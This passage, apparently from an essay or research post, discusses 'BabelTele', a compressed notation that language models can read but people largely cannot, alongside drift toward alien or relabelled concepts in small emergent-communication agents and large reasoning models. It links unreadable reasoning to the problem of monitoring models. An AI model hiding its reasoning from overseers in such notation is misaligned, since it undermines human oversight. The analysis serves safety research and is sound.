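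BabelTele is far from human language by ordinary measures. The base model DeepSeek V4 Pro had a perplexity of 7.7 on the original texts, 7.8 on an ordinary summary and 109 on the BabelTele versions. University students answered questions about the texts less accurately from BabelTele than from the originals, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro remained accurate. This comparison used only ten texts with three questions each, but larger tests confirmed that models could use the compressed text.

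Models from different companies can read each other's BabelTele, so it isn't a code that only its author understands. On one set of 214 questions, DeepSeek's model answered 94.4% correctly from the original documents, 90.2% from versions compressed by either GPT or Claude, and only 78.5% from versions it had compressed itself. The models compressed by different amounts, so we can't tell from these figures whose notation is clearest.

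A likely reason is that the models were all trained on a lot of human writing, including the many languages and notations that BabelTele combines. Few people know all of them. BabelTele still uses human categories, but in an unfamiliar form, and a model can translate them back.

Sullivan and Koller take BabelTele as evidence that language models don't have to work in language people can read. They're right, and this matters for anyone who wants to monitor the models' reasoning. But it is little evidence of whether the models' concepts differ from ours, because unreadable text can still express familiar concepts. Even a readable sentence like "Mike has a hat" may have had a meaning that people don't have a word for.

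### Alien concepts or narrow training

Some of this evidence supports the view that drift is a sign of artificial learners arriving at alien concepts. On this view, English categories survive in a pretrained model only while something keeps them there, and reward training gradually replaces them with whatever categories earn reward. The agents that could communicate about noise are the best example. The random colour systems also support this view, because they show that a code can be efficient without resembling a human language.

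The opposing view is that drift results from narrow tasks and from pairs of agents that talk only to each other. Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents had one partner and one task, telling two pictures apart. The executor in the strategy game confused unit names less when it had to play by several sets of rules. Colour codes moved towards human ones when new learners joined. If these networks naturally ended up with alien concepts, adding rule sets and learners shouldn't have helped as much as it did.

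For small agents, the narrow-training view fits the evidence better, but the evidence doesn't fully vindicate the natural abstraction hypothesis. Several of the conditions that made agents more human-like also included human input, such as English pretraining or a model of human colour vision. The objection that useful abstractions need not be unique also still stands, because even a wide range of tasks could allow more than one good set of categories.

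Drift in large reasoning models is harder to explain. They train on a much wider range of problems than any of these agents, so a narrow task is a less convincing explanation for their drift. But a model rewarded only for its answers writes its reasoning only for itself, so its communication is at least as closed as any pair's.

Difficult new problems may also require concepts that people don't have yet. Those concepts wouldn't be worryingly alien if people could learn them, as mathematicians learn each other's definitions. So far, the clearest examples from Sullivan and Koller's small models look more like relabelling. For example, one model used the phrase "the total cost of the dog" for the price of grooming it, which is a familiar quantity under the wrong name.
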